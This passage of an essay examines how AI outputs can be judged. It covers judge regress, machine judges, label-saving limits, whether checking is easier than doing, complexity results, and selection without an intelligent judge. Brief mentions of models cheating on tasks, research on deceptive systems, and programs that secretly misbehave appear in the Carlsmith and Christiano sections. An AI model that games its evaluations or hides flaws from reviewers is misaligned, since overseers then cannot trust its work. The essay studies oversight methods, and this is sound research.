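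Independent judgments are also hard to get from machines. All the judges in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* came from one family of models, and the paper cites other research that found errors in the same directions across families. Judges from five companies might therefore agree on a wrong verdict.

### Intelligence as an emotional concept

A more radical way to stop the regress is to deny that there is always a fact, independent of the judges' responses, that they could get wrong. In a 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*, Turing called intelligence an "emotional" concept rather than a mathematical one. He wrote that how far we regard something as intelligent is "determined as much by our own state of mind and training" as by its properties. Wheeler's *Deceptive Appearances* (2020) explains that training here means what the judge knows about the subject. Someone who can explain and predict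 a machine's behaviour is less likely to call it intelligent.

Philosophers call a concept response-dependent if people's responses help determine what falls under it. Many think red is such a concept. A tomato that looks red to people with normal sight in good light is red, and it would be odd to ask for a further test of their judgment. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot reads Turing's view of intelligence in the same way. In the version of his game she has in mind, an interrogator first talks in writing to a man and a woman, while the man pretends to be the woman. A computer then takes the man's place and pretends to be human, competing against a real human. On Proudfoot's reading, the computer is intelligent if it fools an average interrogator at least as often as the man did.

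How this affects the regress depends on the kind of response-dependence. On what Wheeler calls the transparency model, being red is just causing the right sensations in the right observers. If intelligence is like that, an average interrogator under the right conditions cannot be wrong about it, and the regress stops with him. He doesn't have to be as clever as the machine, and Turing even required that he not be an expert about machines.

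Wheeler argues that Turing held a different view, the reference-fixing model, which Wheeler illustrates with water. People first picked out water by how it looks, tastes and feels, but whether a liquid is water depends on its chemical structure. A liquid with a different structure would not be water even if everybody mistook it for water. If intelligence is like water, the interrogators' responses identify the first examples, and investigators must then find the underlying process those examples share. The regress starts again because the interrogators can be wrong about a particular machine.

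The transparency model still requires some checking. Someone has to specify the right observers and conditions, and defining them as whichever ones produce correct verdicts would make the theory trivially true. The conditions matter. When interrogators meet contestants one at a time, Wheeler notes, they regularly take humans for machines, presumably because they are anxious not to be fooled. The model may suit jokes, since perhaps a joke is funny if the right people laugh at it, but it is of little use for many of the verdicts that training relies on. For example, a proof can convince everyone who reads it and still be invalid.

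### Machines in the judge's seat

Turing's game tests the computer and not the interrogator. In 1996 Watt proposed an inverted Turing test, in which a machine plays the interrogator and counts as intelligent if it can tell humans from machines. The organisers can score this judge without being better judges themselves, because they know which contestants are human.

Hernández-Orallo doubts that passing the inverted test would be enough to show intelligence. Programs are already better than people at working out the personality, and even the IQ, of social network users from their behaviour online. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, sort humans from machines automatically. He thinks a machine that isn't intelligent might learn to do all of the judging well. If so, a good judge of intelligence need not be intelligent, which would be a problem for the parity claim.

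He also proposes that machines should gradually replace human judges in AI testing. People can train to become better judges, he argues, but their limited mental resources and motivation eventually hold them back. They are also easy to fool. When people tried to distinguish news articles written by GPT-3, a 2020 language model, from articles written by humans, they were right only 52% of the time. A machine judge could keep learning as it tested more candidates.

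In a generative adversarial network, two neural networks train against each other. One, the generator, produces pictures of birds, for example. The other, the judge, receives real and generated pictures and has to say which are real. Every mistake counts against the judge and in the generator's favour, so each has to improve to keep up with the other. The regress of judges can stop here because the training program has a record of where each picture came from. But that record only separates real pictures from generated ones, so the judge can push the generator to match real pictures, not to improve on them.

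To get past this limit, Hernández-Orallo suggests what he calls adversarial testing, in which the candidate has nothing to imitate. A machine tester sets a problem and uses the result to choose the next one, aiming to learn as much as possible about the candidate. Very easy and very hard problems reveal little, so the tester looks for problems the candidate has about an even chance of solving. To find them, it needs a meaningful scale of difficulty, which somebody has to supply or the tester has to learn.

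For some tasks no scale extends beyond the human level. Hernández-Orallo puts these in a "ceiling" category, in which either people supply the ground truth or the task measures likeness to people. The Turing test and the generation of realistic human voices both belong there. He makes a related point about translation, whose quality depends on whether it affects its readers as the original affects its own. A machine might judge all of these more cheaply and consistently than a person, but the standard would still come from people.

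### Judges that change with the candidate

When a judge learns, scores may rise because the candidates have improved or because the judge has become easier to please. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), by Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, addresses this problem in a system where AI agents edit their own code while the judges that score them also evolve. In the paper's experiments with a fixed judge, long searches stalled because the judge gave all the agents about the same score once they were strong enough, leaving no basis for selecting among them.

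Their search runs in stages, and the system keeps the judges fixed during each one. All agents in a stage are therefore scored by the same standard, and a higher score means a better agent by that standard. If the judges could change at any time, "improvement" would have no fixed meaning and the search could go in any direction.

At the checkpoint between two stages, each judge competes with challengers that the search has produced. All of them mark a fixed set of real examples with known answers, called the anchor. The system compares the lower end of the plausible range for each judge's accuracy and keeps the old judge if there is a tie. If a challenger wins, the system erases every score that the old judge gave. In a control experiment that kept those scores, a new judge hardly changed the ranking of the agents.

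Erasing scores creates a lot of work because agents have to be tested again. If the judge could change after every test, the amount of retesting would grow with the square of the length of the run. The researchers therefore make each stage about twice as long as the one before, which keeps the retesting proportional to the length of the run and gives later judges more time to shape the search.

They tried the system on writing scientific papers, which has no automatic checker. A panel of four machine reviewers accepted, on average, 21.8% of the papers by a writer developed with a fixed judge and 38.8% of those by a writer developed with changing judges at a similar cost. All four reviewers preferred the second writer, which is some evidence of real improvement. But one accepted 81% of its papers and another 2%, so the average cannot show whether the papers are worth reading.

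The gains were smaller for mathematical proofs, where the grader was harder to fool. The best prover from the new system averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 3.73 for one developed with a fixed judge and 4.07 for a hand-built system. The hand-built system earned full marks more often, on 55.0% of problems compared with 48.3% for the new system's best prover.

The anchor keeps the judges from drifting, but Iacob and colleagues point out that it also ties them to whatever the anchor can measure. Their reviewers accepted AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as readily as human ones, so they began rewarding new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. A reviewer couldn't succeed by rejecting everything, because it would then do badly on the anchor. The resulting reviewer held both kinds of paper to a similar standard and kept roughly the same accuracy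 on the anchor. Accuracy on the anchor had not been enough to remove the bias, so people had to recognise it and decide to penalise it.

### How many labels a judge can save

An anchor needs trusted labels, and expert labels are slow and expensive to collect. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that a model judge cannot replace most of these labels when it is no more accurate than the model it evaluates.

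Simply trusting such a judge can reverse a ranking. Suppose the judge would get 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. Candidates A and B also get those 80 right, and of the 20 the judge gets wrong, A gets 5 right and B gets 15. A's true score is 85 and B's is 95. But if the judge's answers are used as the key, A scores 95, because it shares 15 of the judge's mistakes, and B scores only 85.

Debiasing methods use a few trusted labels to correct for this. The judge scores a very large number of a model's answers, and experts score a small random sample. Comparing the two sets of scores on the sample shows how far the judge's average is off. The theorem limits how many expert labels any such method can save, under these assumptions:

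- Every answer is either right or wrong, and so is every verdict.
- The experts label a random sample, and the final estimate has to be unbiased, meaning correct on average.
- The judge's verdicts match the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are right.

The last assumption expresses the idea that the judge is no better than the model. It is a fair comparison only if judging the task is about as hard as doing it.

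Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true scores. Even with unlimited free verdicts, the best method makes each expert label worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels. Dorner and colleagues show that under these assumptions ρ² is at most 1/2, so each label is worth at most two.

Suppose experts working alone would have to label 1,000 answers to measure a model's accuracy as precisely as they want. With the judge's help they would still have to label at least 500, and usually more. Say the model is right 90% of the time, and the judge rejects all its wrong answers but also one in six of its right ones. The judge's verdicts are then correct 85% of the time, ρ² is 1/3, and the experts need about 667 labels. If they took the judge's average and corrected it by the whole gap between its verdicts and their own labels in the sample, the result would be less precise than if they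 had ignored the judge. The best method gives the judge's verdicts a weight of only 0.4 in this case.

A high rate of agreement with experts doesn't make a judge useful. A judge that approved every answer would be correct about this model 90% of the time and would save no labels. Dorner and colleagues also calculate that if we know only that a judge agrees with the truth 95% of the time on each model, we can be sure of its ranking only for models whose true scores differ by more than 10 percentage points. Leading models are often much closer than that.

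In experiments with models available in 2024, the possible savings exceeded a factor of two only when a strong model judged a weaker one. The limit on savings rises as the judge gets better. With the standard debiasing method, a judge that makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model has a limit of 20 instead of 2, so 50 labels might replace the 1,000. The savings therefore depend heavily on whether judging work is easier than doing it. Helping the judge, for example by having two models argue opposite sides, could also raise the limit if it made the verdicts more accurate.

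The theorem is about measuring a model's average score, and it doesn't show that a weaker judge is useless for training. It does apply to human judges, including a majority of crowdworkers who are less accurate than the model. Collecting more of their verdicts cannot make up for a lack of trusted labels.

### Whether the regress is vicious

The regress would be vicious if no verdict could count until somebody had certified the judge. Chisholm rejects the corresponding demand on knowledge, quoting Spinoza's remark that to know, we don't need to know that we know. Selection doesn't need certification either, and natural selection worked for billions of years without it. The judge only has to favour better candidates often enough.

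People who build AI systems do need some assurance, because they have to choose a judge and decide how far to trust it. To stop the regress, they need a standard they can trust without relying on another verdict of the same kind. The record of where a picture came from is such a standard, and an anchor can be one if its answers are sound. Neither has to be as intelligent as the judge it is used to check.

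Under the parity claim, every judge would need another judge at least as intelligent to check it. Without that claim, the checks can get easier at each step. A physician can check a program's diagnosis, the patient's later health can check the physician, and a clerk can record whether the patient fell ill. The regress has no such stopping point when every available check is another opinion of the same kind, as with the buyer who wants the best refrigerator by his own long-term values.

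## The case that judging is easier than doing

Each check is easier than the last, as it is from the physician to the clerk, only when checking work is easier than doing it. Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, who both helped to develop training on human feedback, think it usually is. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, called this a general principle that holds in many fields. He argued that sport depends on it, because nobody would know that professional athletes were any good if spectators couldn't see who is winning and who plays well without being able to play well themselves.

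Christiano replied to Wentworth's post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* with examples from work that people already delegate. Reviewing a paper takes less effort than writing one. Investigators often catch a fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. A user can tell that software is useful to him more easily than he could write it.

Leike's most detailed example is a large program written by a language model. A person reviewing it alone will miss many bugs. But if somebody tells him which line is wrong and which input makes it fail, he can run that input and check. Finding a bug and confirming it are both part of judging the program, but confirming is much easier. Leike would therefore have a second model look for bugs and have people confirm them. The reviewer then needs only enough skill to follow a criticism, which is less than he would need to come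 up with it himself.

Leike granted some exceptions. Encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption, and signing your name is easier than deciding whether a scribble is your signature. A listener pointed out that digital signatures are the opposite, since everyone can verify one but nobody can easily produce one without the secret key. Leike also expects people to judge less well as questions get more complex. He doubted that anyone has a good system for telling which economic policies are good.

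### Finding and checking in complexity theory

One of Leike's examples comes from complexity theory, which studies how many steps a computation needs. Suppose someone wants to write 8,633 as a product of two smaller numbers. If he tries dividing it by each prime number in order, the 24th division, by 89, is the first to leave no remainder. Someone who is given the answer, 89 × 97, can check it with a single multiplication. The gap widens for longer numbers, because every two extra digits make this search nearly ten times as long but the multiplication only slightly longer. Faster ways of factoring exist, but the check is still much shorter.

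A program runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input, such as its square or cube. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" has a certificate, a reasonably short piece of evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. For example, 89 is a certificate for the question "Does 8,633 have a factor between 2 and 90?" Every problem in P is also in NP, because a program that can solve the problem doesn't need the certificate. The P versus NP problem is whether the reverse is also true, meaning that every problem whose "yes" answers are easy to check is also easy to solve.

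The definition covers only "yes" answers. A correctly filled grid proves that a Sudoku puzzle has a solution, but there may be no short way to prove that a puzzle has none. Similarly, an input that makes a program fail is a certificate that the program is faulty, but no single input can show that it has no faults.

The standard example of a hard problem in NP is 3-SAT. In one version, a host must say yes or no to each of *n* items for a dinner. Every guest hands in three wishes, such as "serve fish", "serve cake" and "no wine", and is content if the host grants at least one. The host can check whether a menu pleases everyone by reading each guest's list once. He could look for such a menu by trying all 2^*n* possibilities, but for 100 items there are about 10^30. According to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, a web page that tracks the record, the best general method in August 2026 took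 about 1.307^*n* steps, or around 4 × 10^11 for 100 items, ignoring smaller factors. Any problem in NP can be translated into 3-SAT in polynomial time, so a polynomial-time method for the dinner problem would give one for every problem in NP.

Most theorists believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow lists P versus NP among the problems that AI has not solved. He explains that if the two classes were equal, a program could in theory efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof was not too long. A related conjecture was proved on 23 November 2026. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that VP and VNP differ, a statement about algebraic formulas that researchers had regarded since the late 1970s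 as a warm-up for P versus NP.

### The exponential time hypothesis

Even if P and NP differ, finding a solution might be only moderately harder than checking one. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a very wide gap. Under their exponential time hypothesis, there is some constant *c* above zero for which every method of solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case. If so, each additional item on the host's list multiplies the work by a fixed factor.

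In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the hypothesis, and Anthropic soon released a refutation of its own. Fortnow gives the details in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The main factor in the running time of OpenAI's algorithm is

2^O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*),

where O stands for a constant multiple. As *n* grows, the exponent becomes smaller than any fixed fraction of *n*, so the algorithm eventually beats 2^(*cn*) however small *c* is.

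But the gain grows extremely slowly with *n*. Without the constant and the log log *n*, the exponent is *n*/√log *n*, with logarithms to base 2. With 2^100 variables this is *n*/10, and halving it to *n*/20 takes 2^400 variables, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) estimates that even an improved version of Anthropic's algorithm would overtake the best earlier methods on general 3-SAT only at about 2^8,600,000,000 variables. In a simplified model, no algorithm built on the same plan can gain anything below about 2^6,000 variables. Fortnow expects that no version will beat the solvers engineers already use.

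In *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, Strassle and Subercaseaux (2026) extend the result to every problem with checkable certificates. A checker that runs for *t* steps can read at most *t* bits of a certificate, so a program can always find a valid one by trying all 2^*t* possibilities. They prove that 2^O(*t*/√log *t*) steps are enough. Their method cuts the checker's run into short segments, turns each segment into a constraint, and applies the new algorithms to the constraints.

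This requires access to the checker's program. Strassle and Subercaseaux note that the result is false if the checker can consult a random oracle, an imaginary sealed box whose answers are random but fixed. Someone who trains a model on people's ratings is in a similar position. He can collect verdicts but has no program for the rater to cut into segments, so these results don't shorten his search.

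Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, propose returning to an older and weaker conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. They prove that it is equivalent to a statement about 3-SAT and that many results that relied on the exponential time hypothesis still hold under it, with slightly smaller exponents. The table lists the three conjectures from weakest to strongest.

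| Conjecture | Work that 3-SAT needs in the worst case | Status |
|---|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | More than any fixed power of the input length | Open |
| Satisfiability Hypothesis | More than 2^(*n*^0.99), and the same for every other power of *n* below 1 | Open, and consistent with the new algorithms |
| Exponential time hypothesis | At least 2^(*cn*) for some *c* above zero | Refuted in October 2026 |

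The gap between finding a solution and checking one is therefore smaller in theory than many researchers had assumed, but it is no smaller in practice. Nobody has proved that 3-SAT lacks a polynomial-time method, so the case for a large gap still rests partly on researchers' long failure to find one.

The theory also describes a program checking a certificate in an agreed format, which is easier than people reading each other's work. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls that as a new graduate student he spent many hours on a handwritten manuscript until he felt he had checked every step. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind the proof, he had none. He gave up on fully understanding some of the best-known results in his field, and says readers sometimes have to trust the authors and other readers.

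A formal proof in a language such as Lean avoids most of this work, because a program checks each step. OpenAI released a formal proof of its refutation, with a slightly weaker bound. In an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Impagliazzo said it now looks as though AI will do much or most of the solving and leave people to verify and explain, "until next year".

### A program that halts

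Wentworth thinks people draw too general a lesson from NP. By definition, NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so people can conclude at most that checking a solution is easier than finding one among problems where checking is easy.

His counterexample is about programs that halt, or eventually stop. Anyone can write one, such as a program that prints a word and ends, but no general method can decide for every program whether it halts. If such a method existed, a programmer could write a program that applies it to the program's own code and then does the opposite of the verdict, running forever if the verdict is "halts" and stopping if it is "runs forever". The method would be wrong about that program. Running a program and waiting doesn't settle the question either, because there is no limit on how long it may take to halt.

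Christiano replied that a judge doesn't have to settle every case. Anyone can make a pile of sand more than six inches tall by making one of twelve inches. Judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take precise instruments and an exact definition of "tall", but a judge who receives one can ask for a taller pile. Likewise, a judge who asks for a program that halts and gets one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic can tell the programmer to try again.

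Another commenter would ask for a proof along with the program, and reject any proof that is too hard to check. This also deals with a second example from the discussion, that a product of two primes is easy to make but hard to recognise. A judge who receives 8,633 along with its factors can easily check that it is such a product.

A judge who accepts only answers with certificates he can check will reject some good work. He is still better off than reviewers who accept only work they can follow, because he needs to follow only the certificate, not the search that produced it. Training that rewards only what he accepts will also favour candidates that supply certificates. The candidates can then find answers the judge could not have found, but only where good answers have certificates he can check.

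The halting example also depends on there being many acceptable answers. One commenter pointed out that for a problem with a definite yes-or-no answer, checking can never be harder than solving, because the judge can ignore the evidence and solve the problem himself. But a judge who writes a program that halts learns nothing about whether someone else's program halts. Much of what people ask of language models, such as essays, plans and software, also has many acceptable answers.

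Wentworth answered that the danger comes from adversaries, who will look for cases that seem clear but aren't. The judge won't know to send those back. He argued that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. If missing one carried the death penalty, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano replied that nobody would feel competent to write papers either if errors carried the same penalty. He thinks delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching fraud.

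They also disagreed about software, though both accept that writing a secure program is easier than verifying that an arbitrary program is secure. Christiano thinks this is because an attacker has to hide only one flaw, while the defender has to search the whole program. Once somebody has found the flaw, confirming it is usually easy. He looked at entries from a contest for innocent-looking programs that secretly misbehave, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly when someone pointed it out.

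Wentworth said that Christiano would see few counterexamples even if they were common, since people can't list flaws that they don't recognise when they see them. Christiano suggested checking for intermediate cases, such as flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm. If one person can't follow another's argument that a program is vulnerable, the other can prove it by breaking into the program.

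Another commenter objected that a system that reliably points out one real problem after another never reaches the point where people can trust its report that none are left. Christiano did not answer this objection there. Confirming a flaw is like checking a certificate for a "yes" answer, but the claim that there are no flaws is a "no" answer and may have no certificate to check. Confirmed flaws may be enough for training, since they let a judge rank better programs above worse ones, but someone deciding whether to run a dangerous program needs to know whether any flaws remain.

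### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, turns the gap into a prediction about training. His "verifier's law" holds that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it, in direct proportion. He names five conditions:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Verifying a solution takes no more than a few seconds.
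3. It is possible to verify many solutions at the same time.
4. The verdicts follow the quality of the solutions as closely as possible.
5. It is easy to rank many solutions to one problem from better to worse.

None of the five conditions concerns the judge's intelligence. A brilliant expert who needs a week for each verdict fails the second, while a simple program may meet all five. One of Wei's examples is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side one. A program can check whether they fit and measure the outer hexagon, so every attempt gets an exact score.

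Factoring shows why the fifth condition matters. A judge can check a proposed factor of a very long number almost instantly, but a guess that is off by one scores zero, just like a wild guess, so selection cannot favor the closer one. Wei notes that averaging pass-or-fail results over many problems produces a graded score. This score helps improve a model that already solves some of the problems, but it doesn't help find the answer to a problem the model always fails.

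Wei supports his law by observing that AI has so far solved most of the benchmarks proposed for it, and that most of them were easy to verify. But he also notes that a benchmark that didn't meet the first four conditions would struggle to become popular, which makes this evidence weaker than it seems. Without a comparable set of tasks that are hard to verify, nobody can tell how much of the progress is due to easy verification. The law is best read as a rule of thumb, because ease and verifiability have no units with which to test whether they are proportional.

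Verifying work doesn't always take less time than doing it. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Following someone else's data-processing code can take as long as writing one's own. Fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

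Wei also says a layperson can quickly verify that a website like Instagram works, although a team of engineers needs years to build it. But the layperson can see only that the pictures load, not whether strangers can read his messages.

People can often make judging even easier by preparing. An answer key makes it trivial to check the final answer to a competition problem, and a good set of tests can check a program in moments. Suppose the tests take ten hours to write and one second to run, while reading a program takes twenty minutes. Reading is much quicker for a single program, but for 10,000 programs it would take over 3,300 hours, compared with less than 13 for writing and running the tests. Trial and selection produces candidates in such numbers, so it can justify preparation that would be wasteful for a single judgement.

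Preparation works better for some tasks than for others. Wei gives the example of naming a Dutch footballer, where a list of famous ones helps the judge, but an answer that isn't on the list still needs checking. Preparing can also take as much skill as doing the task, and tests miss whatever their author didn't think of.

### Kinds of research

Leike wants AI systems to do alignment research, and he claims that this research, too, is easier to evaluate than to produce. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, thinks that depends on the kind of research, and he sorts fields by how people evaluate work in them.

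| Kind of research | What evaluators rely on | Examples | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | One exact measure | Improving how well a model predicts internet text | Easiest to evaluate |
| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and sometimes mathematics | Physics, biology, most experiments on AI systems | Fairly strong, with clear progress and much agreement |
| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing | Philosophy, futurism, some political debate | Weaker, with lasting disagreement |

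Carlsmith credits the success of science to empirical feedback and formal methods, and he finds fields that lack them harder to evaluate. Neuroscientists have limited access to the brain, and economists often can't run controlled experiments. Theoretical physicists have trouble settling debates that don't lead to testable predictions, though mathematics still helps them.

Alignment research includes all three kinds. Researchers can measure how often a model cheats on its tasks, and they can run experiments and argue over what the results mean, as biologists do. But they also have to judge overall strategies and arguments about dangers that nobody can test yet. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about evaluating the experimental work and worries most about the conceptual work. Some conceptual questions can become experimental, though. As AI systems have become more capable, researchers have begun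 to test ideas about deceptive systems that they could once only discuss.

Lasting disagreement shows that conceptual work is hard to judge, but not that judging it is harder than producing it, because good philosophy is also hard to write. Carlsmith makes the related point that people who think human researchers could solve the alignment problem by themselves seem to assume that those researchers would recognise a solution when they had one.

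Carlsmith adds that this covers only solutions from human beings. People who evaluate a colleague's work usually also know something about how it was produced, for instance that the colleague was trying to do good research and not just to please them. Carlsmith calls using this kind of evidence process-focused evaluation, and calls judging the work itself output-focused evaluation. Process-focused evaluation resembles the way Goldman's novice judges experts whose arguments he can't follow. With an AI system, people may have less evidence about the process, so they have to rely more on the work itself.

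Carlsmith's plan is to automate the experimental research first, because people can evaluate it better, and then use it to develop and test ways of evaluating the rest. The plan could succeed even if unaided people remain poor judges of conceptual work. It would fail if the experimental work could not get far without conceptual advances that nobody can yet judge, a possibility he leaves open.

The examples establish that judging is easier than doing in many fields, but researchers have to measure the size of the gap in each. Leike describes one way to test the judging side. Researchers take a real answer from a model, make a second version with a subtle flaw, and show each evaluator only one of the two to see whether he can find the flaw. This works even for tasks without an answer key, since the researchers know what they changed. A listener objected that evaluators might detect that somebody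 had altered the text without noticing what was wrong with it, and Leike agreed that this could be a problem. He also noted that people tend to insert flaws that are not very hard to find, so evaluators may do better on the test than on a model's own mistakes.

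## The case that selection needs no intelligent judge

An evaluator who looks for a planted flaw has to understand what he is reading. But natural selection produced human beings without any such judge, so selection can produce candidates more intelligent than whatever selects them.

People who doubt that the example of evolution helps AI developers usually reply that evolution needed an enormous number of trials, and that we see only a lineage in which it succeeded.

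### What evolution spent

Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing power it would take to repeat evolution's work. They counted only nervous systems, since engineers don't have to reinvent the chemistry that powers a cell. About 10^19 insects are alive today. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, there would be 10^24 insect neurons, which they raised to 10^25 to include other animals. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second. To run a billion years of this in one year, a computer would need

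10^25 neurons × 10^3 operations per second × 10^9 = 10^37 operations per second.

They gave a range of 10^31 to 10^44 to allow for cruder and more detailed models of neurons. The most powerful supercomputer in 2012 reached 10^16, and they concluded that another century of growth at the usual rate would not close the gap.

Much of this evolutionary effort went into things other than intelligence. A better brain can use more energy and delay an animal's maturity, and where most animals die young, learning has little time to be useful. A lot of selection also went into the contest between parasites and immune systems. Engineers could avoid some of this waste, for example by setting tests that gradually get harder. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether avoiding such waste would reduce the effort needed by 5 orders of magnitude or by 25.

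They also note that scoring the variants typically takes more computation than any other part of an evolutionary algorithm. To find out how good a candidate is, the computer may have to simulate its development, learning and thinking. Natural evolution needed no such simulation because organisms were tested in the real world. An intelligent judge can therefore save a great deal of computation by rejecting hopeless designs at a glance, without testing them. Turing expected his experimenter to work faster than evolution for much the same reason.

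Observers will always find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, however lucky that was, but they need not find clever animals outside their own line of descent. Octopuses, crows and elephants all use tools. The last ancestor that people share with octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, so complex learning has evolved more than once from a very simple nervous system. This evidence is limited because all these animals inherited neurons from that ancestor, and none of them reached the human level.

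The timing of evolution also gives some evidence about how many unlikely steps intelligence required. Suppose the steps had to happen in a fixed order, and each would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where they all happen in time, they tend to be spread across the habitable period, and the time left after the last step is about as long as the gap between steps. Earth probably has a little over a billion habitable years left, which suggests only a few such steps. If there were seven, intelligence would have evolved as early as it did on Earth on only 21% of the planets where it evolved at all. Under this model, it is also unlikely that more than one of the steps happened in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

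These inferences assume that people should reason as if they were a random sample of all observers. The main rival assumption gives even stronger support to the view that intelligence evolves easily. Either way, luck and a huge number of trials explain how the search could succeed without an intelligent judge, but they also make it doubtful that anyone would have the resources to build a mind by copying evolution closely.

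### Games that keep score

A game is a much quicker test than a lifetime. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, described AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. It started with the rules but no advice on how to play well, and its first moves were random.

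AlphaZero's neural network looks at a position and produces a probability for each move, **p**, and a forecast of the result, *v*. A search then uses the network to explore likely continuations and arrives at better move probabilities, **π**, from which the program chooses its move. When the game ends, the rules supply the result *z*, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. Training adjusts the network to reduce

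(*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p**,

along with a term that discourages large weights. The first part is the error in the forecast. The second shrinks as the network's own move probabilities approach those the search arrived at.

The forecast *v* judges a position long before the game is over. It is useless at first, and only the results of finished games correct it, but it becomes good enough to guide superhuman play. A sophisticated judge of chess positions thus developed from one that could only apply the rules.

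After four hours of training, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program with hand-refined rules for evaluating positions. The fully trained version won 28 of their 100 games and drew the other 72, while examining about 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million. AlphaZero also discovered the twelve most common human openings on its own. However, the rules of chess can be used to judge only chess. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

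In self-play the opponent improves along with the learner. A beginner would lose every game against a champion, getting the same score for every attempt, and would soon have nothing left to learn from a weak opponent. Coevolution applies this idea to whole populations, scoring each candidate by its success against the others. Brandeis University's *Absolute or Relative Fitness* explains why this is useful when people want a computer to solve a problem whose answer they don't know. They can see which of two programs wins even though they can't measure how close either has come to the answer.

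The drawback is that the scores no longer measure progress. If all the players improve equally, each still wins half its games. They might even cycle without improving, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. In work on Tron, a game in which each player tries to make the other crash, researchers had to rely on signs such as longer games or results against people, which researchers at Brandeis University call inconclusive. Silver and colleagues had strong outside opponents to test AlphaZero against, so they could show that it had improved.

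### Dropping the fitness function

Intelligence has no agreed definition, unlike winning at chess. In *The Evolutionary Emergence route to Artificial Intelligence*, Channon (1996) argued that researchers who want to evolve intelligence should therefore stop using a fitness function. Instead, they should build a virtual world in which organisms compete and survival determines which are selected.

In *Perpetuating evolutionary emergence*, Channon and Damper go further and argue that a fitness function can select only for what its author specified, so anything else that evolves must come from how the organisms interact. They cite a failed attempt by Zaera, Cliff and Bruten to evolve artificial fish that swim in schools. It apparently failed because the researchers could not write a formula that captured schooling. They concluded that writing such a formula can be at least as hard as designing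 the fish's controller by hand.

Channon and Damper built a world called Geb, usually a 20-by-20 grid. Its organisms, each with its own neural network, could turn, move forward, kill and reproduce. Nobody scored them. In every run, the first species to dominate turned in circles while trying to fight and mate at the same time. In some runs, "rebels" then evolved that could turn to face these organisms and hold their direction while attacking. More species seemed to follow, but the researchers could say only that they differed from the earlier ones.

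It is therefore unclear whether anything more complex was still evolving in Geb. Channon and Damper also admit that the organisms could never acquire a kind of action that the designers had not supplied. They are just as critical of Tierra, the program in which Finney imagined unnoticed intelligences. Tierra is best known for evolving parasites and hosts that resist them, but Channon and Damper show that changing two bits of the original program is enough to produce both.

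These worlds were small and ran on 1990s computers, so their modest results are weak evidence of what a much larger one might produce. A more basic difficulty is that an environment selects for whatever survives in it, which in Geb was spinning on the spot. Someone who wants intelligence still has to choose an environment that favours it and recognise it if it appears.

### Rewards from consequences

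Silver and Sutton keep the reward but want it to depend on an action's consequences, which a person may need little skill to judge. In their example, someone who eats a cake can report whether it was tasty without knowing about baking, whereas an expert who marks the recipe before anyone has baked it needs that knowledge. Both judgments are human, but Silver and Sutton call only the eater's "grounded", because it is based on the result of following the recipe.

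They use history to illustrate how prejudgement limits what an agent can learn. An agent trained to match expert answers 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. More experts from the same period would not have corrected either agent. People got further by making predictions and running experiments. A recent example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that first learned from about 100,000 formal proofs, then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. It reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

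Silver and Sutton list many things that could be measured, including profit, exam results, heart rate and energy use. To choose among these measures, they suggest a second neural network that turns a user's goal into a reward. If the goal is to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and step count. The user would occasionally report how satisfied they are, and the network would adjust the combination. A small amount of human feedback could then direct a large amount of learning.

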